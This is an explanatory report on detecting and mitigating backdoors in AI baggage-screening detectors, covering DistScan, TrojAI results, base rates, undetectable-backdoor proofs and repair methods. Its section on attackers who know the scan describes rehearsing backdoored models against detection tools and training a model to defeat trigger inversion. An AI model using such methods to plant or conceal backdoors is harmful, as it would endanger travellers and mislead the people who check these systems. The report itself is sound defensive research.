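JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all classes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the highest possible value is ln 2, or about 0.69.

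In an invented example, the training data contains 50 per cent knives, 30 per cent guns and 20 per cent scissors:

| | Knives | Guns | Scissors | Divergence from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Model A | 52% | 29% | 19% | about 0.0002 nats |
| Model B | 60% | 34% | 6% | about 0.023 nats |

For Model B, the averages mᵢ are 55, 32 and 13 per cent. The first sum is 0.0191 and the second is 0.0264, so their mean is 0.0228. This is more than a hundred times the figure for Model A, so a limit of 0.005 would flag B and pass A.

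Model B produces far fewer "scissors" boxes than expected from its training data. It could have a backdoor that hides scissors, since Wang and colleagues found that backdoors designed to hide particular classes reduced the predictions for those classes. But a model without a backdoor could produce the same result if it is bad at recognising scissors. The tester would have to check how well the model finds scissors in ordinary bags before suspecting tampering.

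### How well DistScan works

The main test used 288 models, 216 with a backdoor and 72 without. The models covered two detector designs and two collections of everyday photographs. All the backdoors affected the whole scene. DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99 per cent. It found 204 of the 216 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model.

The table gives the average accuracy for each effect. MIA, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024), checks whether the part of a detector that proposes regions disagrees with the part that classifies them. It therefore works only on two-stage detectors, and its column covers only those.

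| What the backdoor does | DistScan | MIA | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides all objects | 97.9% | 83.3% | 50% |
| Gives all objects the same wrong class | 95.8% | 72.2% | 50% |
| Fills the image with false objects | 97.2% | 50% | 50% |

The first row matters most for a checkpoint. DistScan found 70 of the 72 models with a backdoor that hid everything.

These figures are better than a buyer should expect, because the researchers set each tool's limit at the value that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing. A buyer can't choose the limit that way without knowing which models have a backdoor. A buyer could instead set it from clean models alone, which the researchers also tried, but would need several trustworthy models of the same kind.

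Other settings matter just as much. For Faster R-CNN models trained on the larger photo collection, raising the cut-off in the fourth step from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced average accuracy from 95 to 68 per cent. Using random whole images instead of crops reduced it to 69 per cent. The right settings for bag images are unknown, and a laboratory could find them only by trying different settings on baggage models with known backdoors.

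Wang and colleagues then tested DistScan on 360 more models in 18 settings, with additional backdoor effects and detector designs. Its mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of limit, so 0.87 is a fairer guide than 96.99 per cent accuracy to how the tool performs on unfamiliar models. That score is far better than guessing, but a model that passes could easily have a backdoor.

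DistScan needs less access than trigger inversion, but more than an airport is likely to have. If the software raises an alarm at a score of 0.5, the tool needs boxes with scores a thousand times lower, which never reach the screener's display. The supplier would have to provide them, along with the training counts. If those counts are wrong, the tool can flag a clean model or miss a backdoored one. The method also needs at least two classes. If the software labels every detection "prohibited item", that class makes up 100 per cent of both the training data and the output, so the divergence is always zero.

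Some tools for classifiers need only black-box access. In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) create a grid of mixtures of three clean images, including exaggerated ones that go well beyond the originals. They run the model on each mixture and colour a map by the class it predicts. In a clean model, the classes of the three original images cover large areas of the map. In a backdoored model, these areas are smaller, and the attacker's target class tends to surround them.

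Despite its name, Model X-ray has nothing to do with X-ray images. It requires one answer for each picture, so it wouldn't work on a baggage detector without changes. A tester might use "alarm" and "no alarm" as the two answers, but nobody appears to have shown that its maps would still reveal a backdoor.

### What changes with X-ray images of bags

ODSCAN and DistScan were tested on photographs, aerial views and synthetic scenes. Trigger inversion would have to work differently on baggage images, because its standard formula replaces part of the image with a pattern, whereas in a flat X-ray image an added object only absorbs more of the beam.

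Suppose that 60 per cent of the beam gets through the contents of a bag, but only 10 per cent gets through where there is also a knife. Someone adds an object that lets half the beam through. The two figures fall to 30 and 5 per cent, because the transmissions multiply:

new transmission = old transmission × e^(−μx)

where μ and x are the values for the added object. The area around the knife is still six times as bright as the knife. A pasted pattern could set both places to 90 per cent and erase the knife, which no real object could do.

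Limiting the search to patterns that a real object could produce should narrow it. An added object can only darken a flat image, so the tool can rule out every pattern that brightens it. On a machine that measures at two energies, the two readings also have to be consistent, because both depend on the same material and thickness, so the tool can't vary the displayed colours as freely as it could in a photograph. If the scanner takes pictures from several sides, one object has to account for what appears in all of them.

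Leaving out physically impossible patterns should rarely exclude a real trigger, since an attacker at a checkpoint has to use a real object. It should also reduce false alarms from patterns that fool a clean model on a computer but could never occur in a bag. However, if the simulation gets the physics even slightly wrong, the search could miss the real trigger.

The search also needs a limit on how much of the X-ray beam the added object may absorb. Enough dense material in front of a knife hides it from any model, clean or backdoored, so without a limit the tool would report this effect as a backdoor in every model it examined.

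The pasting formula is more accurate for CT scans than for flat images. Each cell of a CT scanner's three-dimensional image describes the material at one place in the bag, so an object added to an empty space replaces the air there. The formula is still not exact, because dense metal can leave streaks elsewhere in the volume.

The third dimension makes the search much larger. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 values to choose, but a cube with sides of 20 cells has 8,000. A volume with sides of 300 cells contains about 9 × 10¹³ possible boxes, about 45,000 times as many as a flat image of 300 by 300 pixels. The object can also turn in any direction. ODSCAN's shortcuts would help, but its seven minutes per model don't show how long a three-dimensional search would take.

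It isn't clear whether the narrower choice of patterns or the larger space would matter more. All of this is inferred from how scanners work, not from tests on baggage models. Weight analysis and DistScan don't try to reconstruct the trigger, so a laboratory could try them on a baggage model without first simulating X-rays. The laboratory would still need reference models for weight analysis, or the candidate boxes and training counts for DistScan.

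## How far can a clean scan result be trusted?

Most detection rates for tools such as ODSCAN and DistScan come from their developers. A buyer who scans a baggage model and finds nothing needs to know how well these tools work on models their developers have never seen. The largest test of that kind was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in 2019, and the final report followed in January 2026.

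### How TrojAI tested the tools

IARPA's programme summary, *TrojAI*, gives the programme's aim as detecting backdoors in finished AI systems before anyone uses them. Buyers of baggage-screening systems face the same problem. Four lead contractors developed detection tools, while other organisations, including NIST, built the models and did the testing.

The programme ran in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. For every round, the testers trained a collection of models, put a backdoor in about half of them, and split the collection into training, test and holdout sets. Teams received the training set with the answers. The test set stayed on NIST's servers, partly because the testers wanted tools that worked unattended, and researchers with access to the models could have solved some cases by hand. A team could submit its tool about twice a day, and NIST ran it without an internet connection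 and returned the scores. NIST also kept back the holdout set to check whether a team had fitted its tool to the test set through repeated submissions. Over the whole programme, the testers built 19,264 models, according to Reese and colleagues.

For each model, a tool had to output a probability p that it contained a backdoor. NIST at first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the backdoored models and −ln(1 − p) over the clean ones, so lower is better. A tool that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69. A confident mistake, such as 0.99 for a clean model, scores 4.6 on that model. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting them, so the programme eventually made AUROC its main measure. AUROC depends only on whether backdoored models get higher probabilities than clean ones.

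### The two object-detection rounds

Round 10 used object detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) describes a training set of 144 models, half of them with a backdoor. The test set, which NIST has since released, also had 144 models.

Round 13 opened in March 2023 and was meant to be harder. NIST's page for the round, *object-detection-feb2023*, lists 128 training, 192 test and 192 holdout models, though the final report counts 121, 185 and 180. The images were aerial photographs and street scenes with invented traffic signs pasted in. The backdoors could delete bounding boxes, move them, add false ones or change their class. The testers also put trigger patterns into the training inputs of some clean models without changing the labels, so having seen an odd pattern in training didn't by itself mean that a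 model had a backdoor.

In *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) told participants that the object-detection-feb2023 models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO. Spare capacity can make a backdoor harder to find.

| | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, test and holdout models | 144, 144, 144 | 128, 192, 192 |
| Detector designs | 2 | 3 |
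| Trigger inversion: AUROC | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Trigger inversion: cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Weight analysis: AUROC | – | 0.75 |
| Weight analysis: cross-entropy | – | 0.64 |

Trigger inversion did well in both rounds, though its scores were lower in Round 13. The images, the designs and the spare capacity all changed between the rounds, so we can't tell from the scores what made Round 13 harder. Weight analysis in Round 13 had a cross-entropy hardly better than the 0.69 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time.

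An AUROC of 0.93 is compatible with quite different error rates, and it is not the percentage of backdoors the tool finds. A tool that only answers yes or no would reach 0.93 by finding 91 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the clean ones, since its AUROC is the average of 0.91 and 0.95. A tool with the same AUROC whose scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width would find only about 67 per cent at the same false-positive rate. A buyer should therefore ask for both error rates at the score threshold the tester will use.

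The scores may understate how well a scan could work for a buyer, because NIST allowed ten minutes of computing per model in Round 13, and a laboratory checking one baggage product could run a search for days. But the tools also had advantages that a buyer may lack, such as the complete weights, sample images and a standard published design.

### Tools that learn the test

A detection tool can overfit, meaning it memorises the models it was trained on and does worse on new ones. The testers saw this in Round 4, which used image classifiers. One team's second, third and fourth submissions scored very well on the training set but poorly on the withheld test and holdout sets. Its next submission did worse on the training set and better on the other two. The testers found no sign that teams had also fitted their tools to the test set, because scores there were not much better than on the holdout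 set.

A tool can avoid overfitting and still work only on the type of model it was designed for. The testers measured this by running tools from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's Round 3 tool did well on Round 3 and badly on Rounds 2 and 4. Another team improved with practice, and some of its Round 4 tools also did well on Round 2 and passably on Round 3. These rounds had a similar task and similar images, so a tool's performance could drop much further in a move from photographs to three-dimensional scans of bags.

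Reese and colleagues report that many tools still worked when the model design or source images changed, but were extremely sensitive to other factors, including how long the model had trained and how accurate it was. A supplier might treat these details as trade secrets. Without them, a laboratory can't tell whether a baggage model resembles the ones on which the tool worked.

Even a large collection of models covers few of the possibilities. For one image-classification round, the testers calculated that the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million models, of which they could analyse about 300. A laboratory testing tools for baggage would have to build its own collection, and it would learn more if several groups planted the backdoors independently, because a tool could easily pick up one group's habits.

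### Backdoored or just flawed?

In Round 10, the testers checked the results of each team's best tool on every model. For 8 of the 72 clean models, at least half of the teams' tools wrongly reported a backdoor. Chance alone would probably produce fewer such overlaps. If there were four teams and each tool wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the clean models at random, two or more tools would flag the same model in about 4 of the 72 cases.

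These models were candidates for natural trojans, which arise by accident. Reese and colleagues give the example of software that sorts aerial photographs by type of site. Schools usually have football pitches and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to label sites with pitches as schools. An army could then hide a base by building a pitch on it, and the pitch would work much like a planted trigger.

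The testers found that many of the misjudged models had gone through stronger adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on deliberately altered images so that it is fooled by them less often. A supplier who carefully hardens a model this way might therefore be more likely to get a false positive. However, the pattern didn't appear in every round, and many clean models with the same training raised no suspicion.

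Round 11, which used traffic-sign classifiers, offered a more direct test. The researchers searched clean and backdoored models for small patches that would make them misread a sign, and found some in both. In the backdoored models, some of the most effective patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. With those excluded, the two groups of models looked much the same. No remaining patch of the size and position used for the planted triggers worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

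A pattern that succeeds nearly every time is therefore better evidence of tampering than one that succeeds in half the images. But this is partly because the testers generally kept a backdoored model only if its backdoor worked reliably, and an attacker might accept a less reliable one. The programme tried its tools on weaker backdoors only in language models. In a question-answering round, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. In a round with larger models, four tools that had scored a perfect 1.0 did worse, and at least one fell to roughly the level of guessing, though this comparison used only 12 weakly backdoored models.

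Testers can look for natural weaknesses with ordinary labelled images by comparing how often the model makes mistakes with and without some feature. Reese and colleagues use the statistic

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of n and n′ images, and p* is the error rate in both groups together. Suppose a baggage model misses 30 of 200 knives scanned in one type of tray and 10 of 200 in another. Then p is 0.15, p′ is 0.05 and p* is 0.10, which gives a z of about 3.3. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests. A tester who tries many features has to set a stricter limit, because about one harmless feature in twenty will give a z above 2 or below −2.

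A result like this would help explain a positive scan. If the suspicious pattern resembles the edge of the tray, poor training data is more likely to be the cause than sabotage. But the comparison would not reveal a planted trigger that never occurs in the test images.

### What a result means when backdoors are rare

Half of the models in TrojAI's object-detection rounds had a backdoor. In real procurement the share is presumably far smaller, and this changes what a scan result means. Suppose that 1 baggage model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scan finds 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Those error rates are close to the favourable reading of the Round 13 score. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

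| | Scan flags the model | Scan finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All models | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 flagged models, only 90 have a backdoor, so the chance that a flagged model has one is about 2 per cent. A clean result lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 9,500, because 10 of the 94,915 models that pass the scan have a backdoor.

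Nobody knows the true share for baggage software. The same scan would give these results for other starting points:

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a positive result | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 2, as in TrojAI | 95% | 9.5% |

A buyer with a specific reason for suspicion, such as a break-in at the supplier, should start from a lower row of the table. Even after a clean scan, that buyer faces a higher risk of a backdoor than a buyer with no such reason faced before scanning.

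The table also shows why the probability a tool reports can mislead. If half of the models a tool was trained on had backdoors, as in TrojAI, a reported probability of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, is based on that split. If only 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the same result gives odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9 per cent.

The false-positive rate matters a great deal, and it is hard to measure accurately with a small collection of models. If a tool wrongly flags 4 of the 72 clean models in the Round 10 test set, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 14 per cent. If 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, the chance that a flagged model is backdoored would be about 6 per cent at the lower rate and 0.6 per cent at the higher one.

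A second tool would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two positive results would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1.8 to about 25 per cent, and two clean results would lower it to 0.001 per cent. Some models misled several TrojAI teams at once, which suggests that real tools share some of their mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller. Combining tools still helped in one image-classification round, where the testers combined 17 tools from three teams and got a cross-entropy about 0.08 lower than that of the best single-team combination.

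A supplier shouldn't lose a contract over one positive scan, since the result is probably a false alarm. The result does justify a closer look at that model, because the chance of a backdoor is about 18 times what it was before the scan.

### An attacker who knows the scan

The 90 per cent figure is an average over backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade this tool. Someone who sabotages a baggage model may know the tool, since many detection methods are public, as are many of the models used to test them. NIST has even released the holdout set of Round 10. An insider at the supplier could also find out about the scan, because the buyer has to ask for the model's weights.

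An attacker with a copy of the scanning tool can check a model before delivering it. Suppose the tool misses one backdoored model in ten at random. An attacker who makes ten backdoored models has about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), and would deliver only a model that passed. A tool that finds 90 per cent of backdoored models in a benchmark would therefore miss every one that this attacker delivers.

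An attacker may also be able to exploit the assumptions behind trigger inversion. For example, the method can struggle when several triggers lead to the same answer. One of the TrojAI teams studied why trigger inversion succeeds, then showed that an attacker could train a model to defeat it while keeping the backdoor working.

If s is the share of backdoored models that the scan finds and 5 per cent is still the false-positive rate, a clean result multiplies a small starting risk by about (1 − s)/0.95:

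| Share of backdoored models the scan finds | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the scan flags backdoored models exactly as often as clean ones, so a clean result leaves the risk at its starting value of 1 in 1,000.

A buyer can make it harder for an attacker to rehearse against its scanning tools by not revealing which ones it uses. Secrecy is more useful against backdoors than in laboratory tests of ordinary detection. The buyer can also keep the model and scan it again when new tools appear, since an attacker can't rehearse against tools that don't exist yet.

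### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

Better tools will not catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any tool that runs in a realistic time, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

An honest training procedure returns a model h, while a dishonest one returns a model h̃ and a secret key. The key lets its holder slightly change almost any input x to get an input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Any efficient test would then flag backdoored and clean models almost equally often, as in the last row of the table above.

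"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes a way to add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can create and others can check but not forge. The backdoor takes effect only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model (black-box access) has no efficient way to find an input on which it differs from the original clean version, even if they can query that version too. The proof does not cover testers who can read the model's weights.

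Their other result covers white-box access, but only for much simpler models than a baggage detector. They prove it for random Fourier features, a method that computes fixed random features of the input and trains only a simple model on top of them, and show a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker uses the correct training data and procedure but tampers with the random numbers the procedure starts from. A tester who has the weights, the training data and those random numbers still can't efficiently detect the tampering.

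Neither result shows that an ordinary poisoned object detector is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition, because such data tends to leave statistical traces. The signature construction may also be hard to use at a checkpoint because it relies on small, exact changes to the input. Someone packing a suitcase can't control the exact values in a scan, and noise alters them slightly each time. A person with access to the image data inside the system might be able to make the changes there.

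A more recent result concerns backdoors that come only from the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether such a backdoor could have a trigger rule that only the attacker can work out, and proves that it could not. The argument is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on examples labelled according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger.
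2. If the backdoor works, the finished model reacts to triggers and ignores nearly everything else. Watching when it reacts is therefore a way of telling triggers from other inputs.
3. The training procedure has thus learned the rule from the labelled examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

If the backdoor misses 5 per cent of triggers and reacts to 1 per cent of other inputs, the defender's reconstruction of the secret trigger rule will typically be wrong on at most 5 per cent of inputs. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant in this way. In experiments with four language models, the attack's success and the accuracy of the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn.

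The three results fit together because they assume different things:

| Result | What the tester has | Models it covers | How the backdoor gets in | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Black-box access | Any | The attacker alters the model to check for a signature | No efficient test finds an input that reveals it |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | White-box access and the training data | Two simple types | The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training | No efficient test can tell the model from a clean one |
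| Kaneko | White-box access and labelled examples of the trigger | Any type of network | Only through the labels of poisoned examples | The defender can learn the trigger rule |

Kaneko states that the proof is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A buyer who scans a new baggage model has no examples of the trigger, so the result offers little help at that stage. It could help investigators after an attack if they had enough scans of bags where the backdoor made the software miss a weapon. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues on hiding a key in the weights, and by Christiano and colleagues on backdoors that no defence can stop when the attacker chooses the model's function directly.

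TrojAI's scores provide little evidence about these cases, and Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the problems for future research. Instead of scanning the model, a client could have the developer prove that the training ran correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to do this in which the client supplies the random numbers or several parties generate them together. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it suits a client that has chosen the data and the procedure and only rents the machines. An airport buys a finished product from a company that chose the data and the procedure itself, so even with a proof the airport would have to trust those choices.

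## What can be done with a model that cannot be cleared?

An airport may have to decide what to do with a model that a scan has flagged, or with one that passed a scan but comes from a supplier the airport no longer trusts. In both cases, nobody can say for certain whether the model has a backdoor. The airport or its supplier can try to repair the model, clean the images before the model analyses them, add another detector, have screeners view more images, or replace the model.

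### Repairing the model

The most reliable repair, and the most expensive, is to retrain the model from scratch using trusted data, code and starting weights. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that whoever holds a suspect model may lack the original training data or the computing power. An airport has no collection of scanned weapons, so only the supplier could retrain a baggage model. That wouldn't help if the person who tampered with the model still works for the supplier.

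Less demanding methods change the weights of the existing model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those hardly active on ordinary images. According to *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), fine-tuning has generally worked better than pruning, but its performance drops faster when clean data is scarce.

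Plain fine-tuning is weak against backdoors because a backdoored model already gives the right answers on clean images. Its loss is therefore close to zero, and training does little to change the trigger feature. To get around this, one of the TrojAI teams first retrained the model on randomly labelled images, which erased both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and then taught it the ordinary task again with a few correctly labelled images.

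TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (drop in attack success rate / original attack success rate) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before repair)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95 to 19 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, it removes 0.8 of the attack success and keeps 0.9 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1.

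Reese and colleagues report these results for image classifiers, mainly of street signs:

| Method | Attacks that still succeed | Accuracy on ordinary images, backdoored models | Accuracy on ordinary images, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

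(The report's text gives 0.94 for the last method.) Pruning reduced the clean models' accuracy to only 51 per cent, so a false alarm from a scan could lead a supplier to ruin a good model.

The two better methods use an additional network that compares the model's internal signals for a new image with those for 300 reference images. The team trained this network on 288 classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and on images containing the triggers. Nobody has published such a collection for baggage detectors.

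Object detectors are harder to repair. Dunnett and colleagues tried four methods from image classification, based on fine-tuning and pruning, with about 5 per cent of the clean training data. Even the best left a median attack success rate of 94.5 per cent on everyday photographs and 65.3 per cent on traffic signs.

Their own method picks an object in a clean image and searches for a small change, inside the object's box, that makes the detector miss or mislabel it. It then trains the detector to recognise the object despite the change, and repeats the process with other objects. The search tends to find the same weak points that the backdoor uses, so the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. The method reduced the median attack success rate to 16.3 per cent on the photographs and 3.7 per cent on the traffic signs, but lowered the detector's performance on clean images by up to about a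 tenth.

The results were worse for object disappearance. After the repair, the trigger still hid 38 per cent of objects in the photographs and 25 per cent of the traffic signs.

Repairing a model can also greatly reduce its accuracy on one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. Song and colleagues tested six repair methods on image classifiers and, for each, selected the version with the best overall accuracy among those with an attack success rate of at most 10 per cent. In one case, overall accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points, but accuracy on one class fell by 52 points. In another, overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points while accuracy on one class fell by 25. The damaged class was often not the one the attacker had chosen, and different methods damaged different classes.

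If baggage software has eight equally weighted weapon classes, a 40-point drop in its score on knives alone would lower its average score by only 5 points. Anyone who accepts a repaired model should therefore compare its scores on each class before and after the repair.

Testers who repair a model without knowing the trigger would have no direct way to check that the repair worked, because they can't measure the attack success rate without it. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors that seemed to be gone could return, so a repaired baggage model might need checking again after each later round of training. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely, without harming the model's ordinary performance, remains unsolved.

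### Cleaning the image first

The software could instead try to disable the trigger in each image and leave the model as it is. ODPure, the tool that Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026, needs only black-box access and works in three steps:

1. **Corrupt.** The tool makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, at three strengths each. Some kinds of damage disable a trigger and others hardly affect it, so the tool uses many.
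2. **Reconstruct.** An image-restoration model, trained on a large collection of other pictures, repairs each copy. It tends to restore ordinary objects, because it has learned what they look like, but often fails to restore the trigger.
3. **Select.** The detector analyses all 45 copies. The tool groups boxes of the same class that lie in nearly the same place, discards groups with fewer than about ten boxes, and keeps the box with the highest score from each remaining group.

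Suppose a trigger hides a knife, and the damage disables the trigger in 20 of the 45 copies. If the detector finds the knife in 15 of those 20, that group is large enough for the knife to reappear. If the damage disables the trigger in only 8 copies, the knife stays hidden.

ODPure's clearest result was against the misclassification backdoor mentioned earlier, which had reduced a detector's accuracy (mAP) on COCO photographs to 0.4 per cent. ODPure restored accuracy to 52.0 per cent, close to the 52.8 per cent for clean images, and cut the attack success rate from 94.6 to 1.5 per cent. With a different detector design, 16.3 per cent of the attacks on COCO still succeeded.

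Disappearance attacks were again harder to prevent, and between 19 and 28 per cent still succeeded, depending on the detector and the photographs. When the researchers simulated attackers who knew about the defence, as many as 56 per cent succeeded.

Across the 12 main tests, accuracy after cleaning ranged from 2.7 points below the clean baseline to 4.7 points above it. The gains probably come from the restoration step, which also repairs flaws in the original photographs. This range doesn't precisely show the loss on ordinary images, because the misclassification tests measured accuracy after cleaning on images that had contained the trigger.

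Blurring alone would be a poor substitute. In one test on COCO it reduced accuracy to 42.8 per cent, and 34.5 per cent of the disappearance attacks still succeeded. (The paper gives both 52.4 and 78.3 per cent as the accuracy before blurring, for what appears to be the same test.)

Blur could be especially harmful in X-ray images of bags because it makes thin objects fainter. Suppose a blade seen edge-on is one pixel wide and lets 10 per cent of the beam through, while its surroundings let through all of it. If the blur averages five neighbouring pixels, the value of the blade's pixel rises from 0.1 to (0.1 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.82, so the blade goes from 90 percentage points darker than its surroundings to 18. The middle of a gun part 20 pixels wide would stay as dark as before.

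The restoration model might recover a thin blade, or it might smooth it away as noise. Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure only on photographs, and there appears to be no published test of it on X-ray images. A developer would probably need a restoration model trained on bag scans, and for CT scanners, one that works in three dimensions.

An airport could limit the harm from cleaning by running the detector on both the original and the cleaned image and raising an alarm if either shows a weapon. Cleaning then couldn't remove an alarm that the original image would have raised. Checking both images would add some false alarms, and a thin blade could still go undetected in a bag that carries the trigger.

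ODPure is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per photograph on one graphics processor. Even if a bag scan took no longer, a lane that scanned four bags a minute would keep a processor fully busy. For now, the tool is better suited to checking stored images overnight. If cleaning a stored scan reveals a weapon that the software missed, investigators have a specific bag to examine.

### Adding a second detector

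An airport could run two detection models on every scan and send the bag to a screener if either raises an alarm. If each misses 10 per cent of weapons and their failures are independent, together they miss 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). If one has a backdoor that makes it miss every weapon when the trigger is present, the other still finds 90 per cent of them.

Real detectors are unlikely to fail independently. A knife hidden behind electronics is difficult for any model, and two developers may both have too few examples of it. If both models miss a share p of weapons and the correlation between their misses is ρ (rho), the share that both miss is

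p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

With p at 10 per cent, this gives:

| Correlation between the misses | Weapons that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A shared backdoor is much worse, because both models could miss every weapon when the trigger is present. Two companies' models could share a backdoor if the companies bought images from the same source or started from the same pretrained weights. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* cites a survey in which 48.1 per cent of respondents relied on third-party models. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to check all the outside data and models it uses. Two products from one supplier offer even less protection, since the same employee may have access to both.

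A buyer who wants two independent systems should ask both suppliers where their training images and starting weights came from, and who can install updates. Using different model designs is not enough, because two designs trained on the same poisoned images can learn the same trigger.

There are few products to choose from, since no scanner on ECAC's July 2026 list appears with APIDS software from more than one company. A second detector would also add false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless bags and these errors are independent, the two together flag 9.75 per cent, which nearly doubles the screeners' work on alarms.

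In return, the airport gets a continuous check on both models. Whenever a screener confirms a weapon that only one detector found, the airport knows the other missed it. By keeping these scans, the airport can look for patterns in the misses, which a single detector would not reveal.

Scanners approved for use with APID software already have an explosives algorithm, which serves as a limited second detector. If the prohibited-items model fails, the algorithm can still detect explosives, but not guns, knives or other weapons. A screener who checks a bag because of an explosives alarm may notice a knife, but an airport can't rely on that. The explosives algorithm is a separate safeguard only if the two programs don't share a model and nobody can replace both with one update.

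### Having people view cleared images

Screeners can view a random share of the images on which the software raised no alarm. If they view 10 per cent of these images and recognise 80 per cent of the weapons in them, they catch 8 per cent (0.10 × 0.80) of the weapons that the software missed. If they view every image, they catch 80 per cent.

| Share of cleared images viewed | Chance of catching one attempt | Chance of catching at least one of ten attempts |
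|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 57% |
| 25% | 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 40% | 99% |
| 100% | 80% | almost 100% |

Viewing a random 10 per cent of images is more useful against a group that uses the same backdoor repeatedly than against a single attempt. One discovery can expose the problem at every airport that uses the model. A system separate from the detection software should choose the images, since anyone who can tamper with the model might otherwise influence the choice too.

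The labour required differs just as much. If viewing an image takes ten seconds, checking all 4.8 million carry-on items that TSA screens each day would take about 13,300 hours, and checking a tenth of them would take about 1,330.

The 80 per cent figure may be too optimistic, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of how to reduce missed cancers, cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1 per cent of images as when they appeared in half. Trained security officers show the same effect. Real guns are far rarer, at roughly 1 in 270,000 carry-on items in the TSA figures.

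*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains part of the reason. When targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image, decide more quickly that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target. They also raise fewer false alarms, so they are partly being more cautious about reporting targets, not just paying less attention.

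Workload also affects how well screeners find threats. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a four-month study at an international airport, 22 screeners viewed bag images for up to 60 minutes at a time. Their hit rate stayed stable when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, they sped up and found fewer threats. Screeners might therefore catch more threats per image by viewing a tenth of the images carefully than by hurrying through all of them, but their hit rate would have to be about ten times as high to catch as many in total.

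Threat image projection partly makes up for the rarity of real weapons, and Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that its feedback may improve screeners' performance. The projections should also appear in images without an alarm, because screeners who only ever find threats in images with one will learn to expect nothing in the others.

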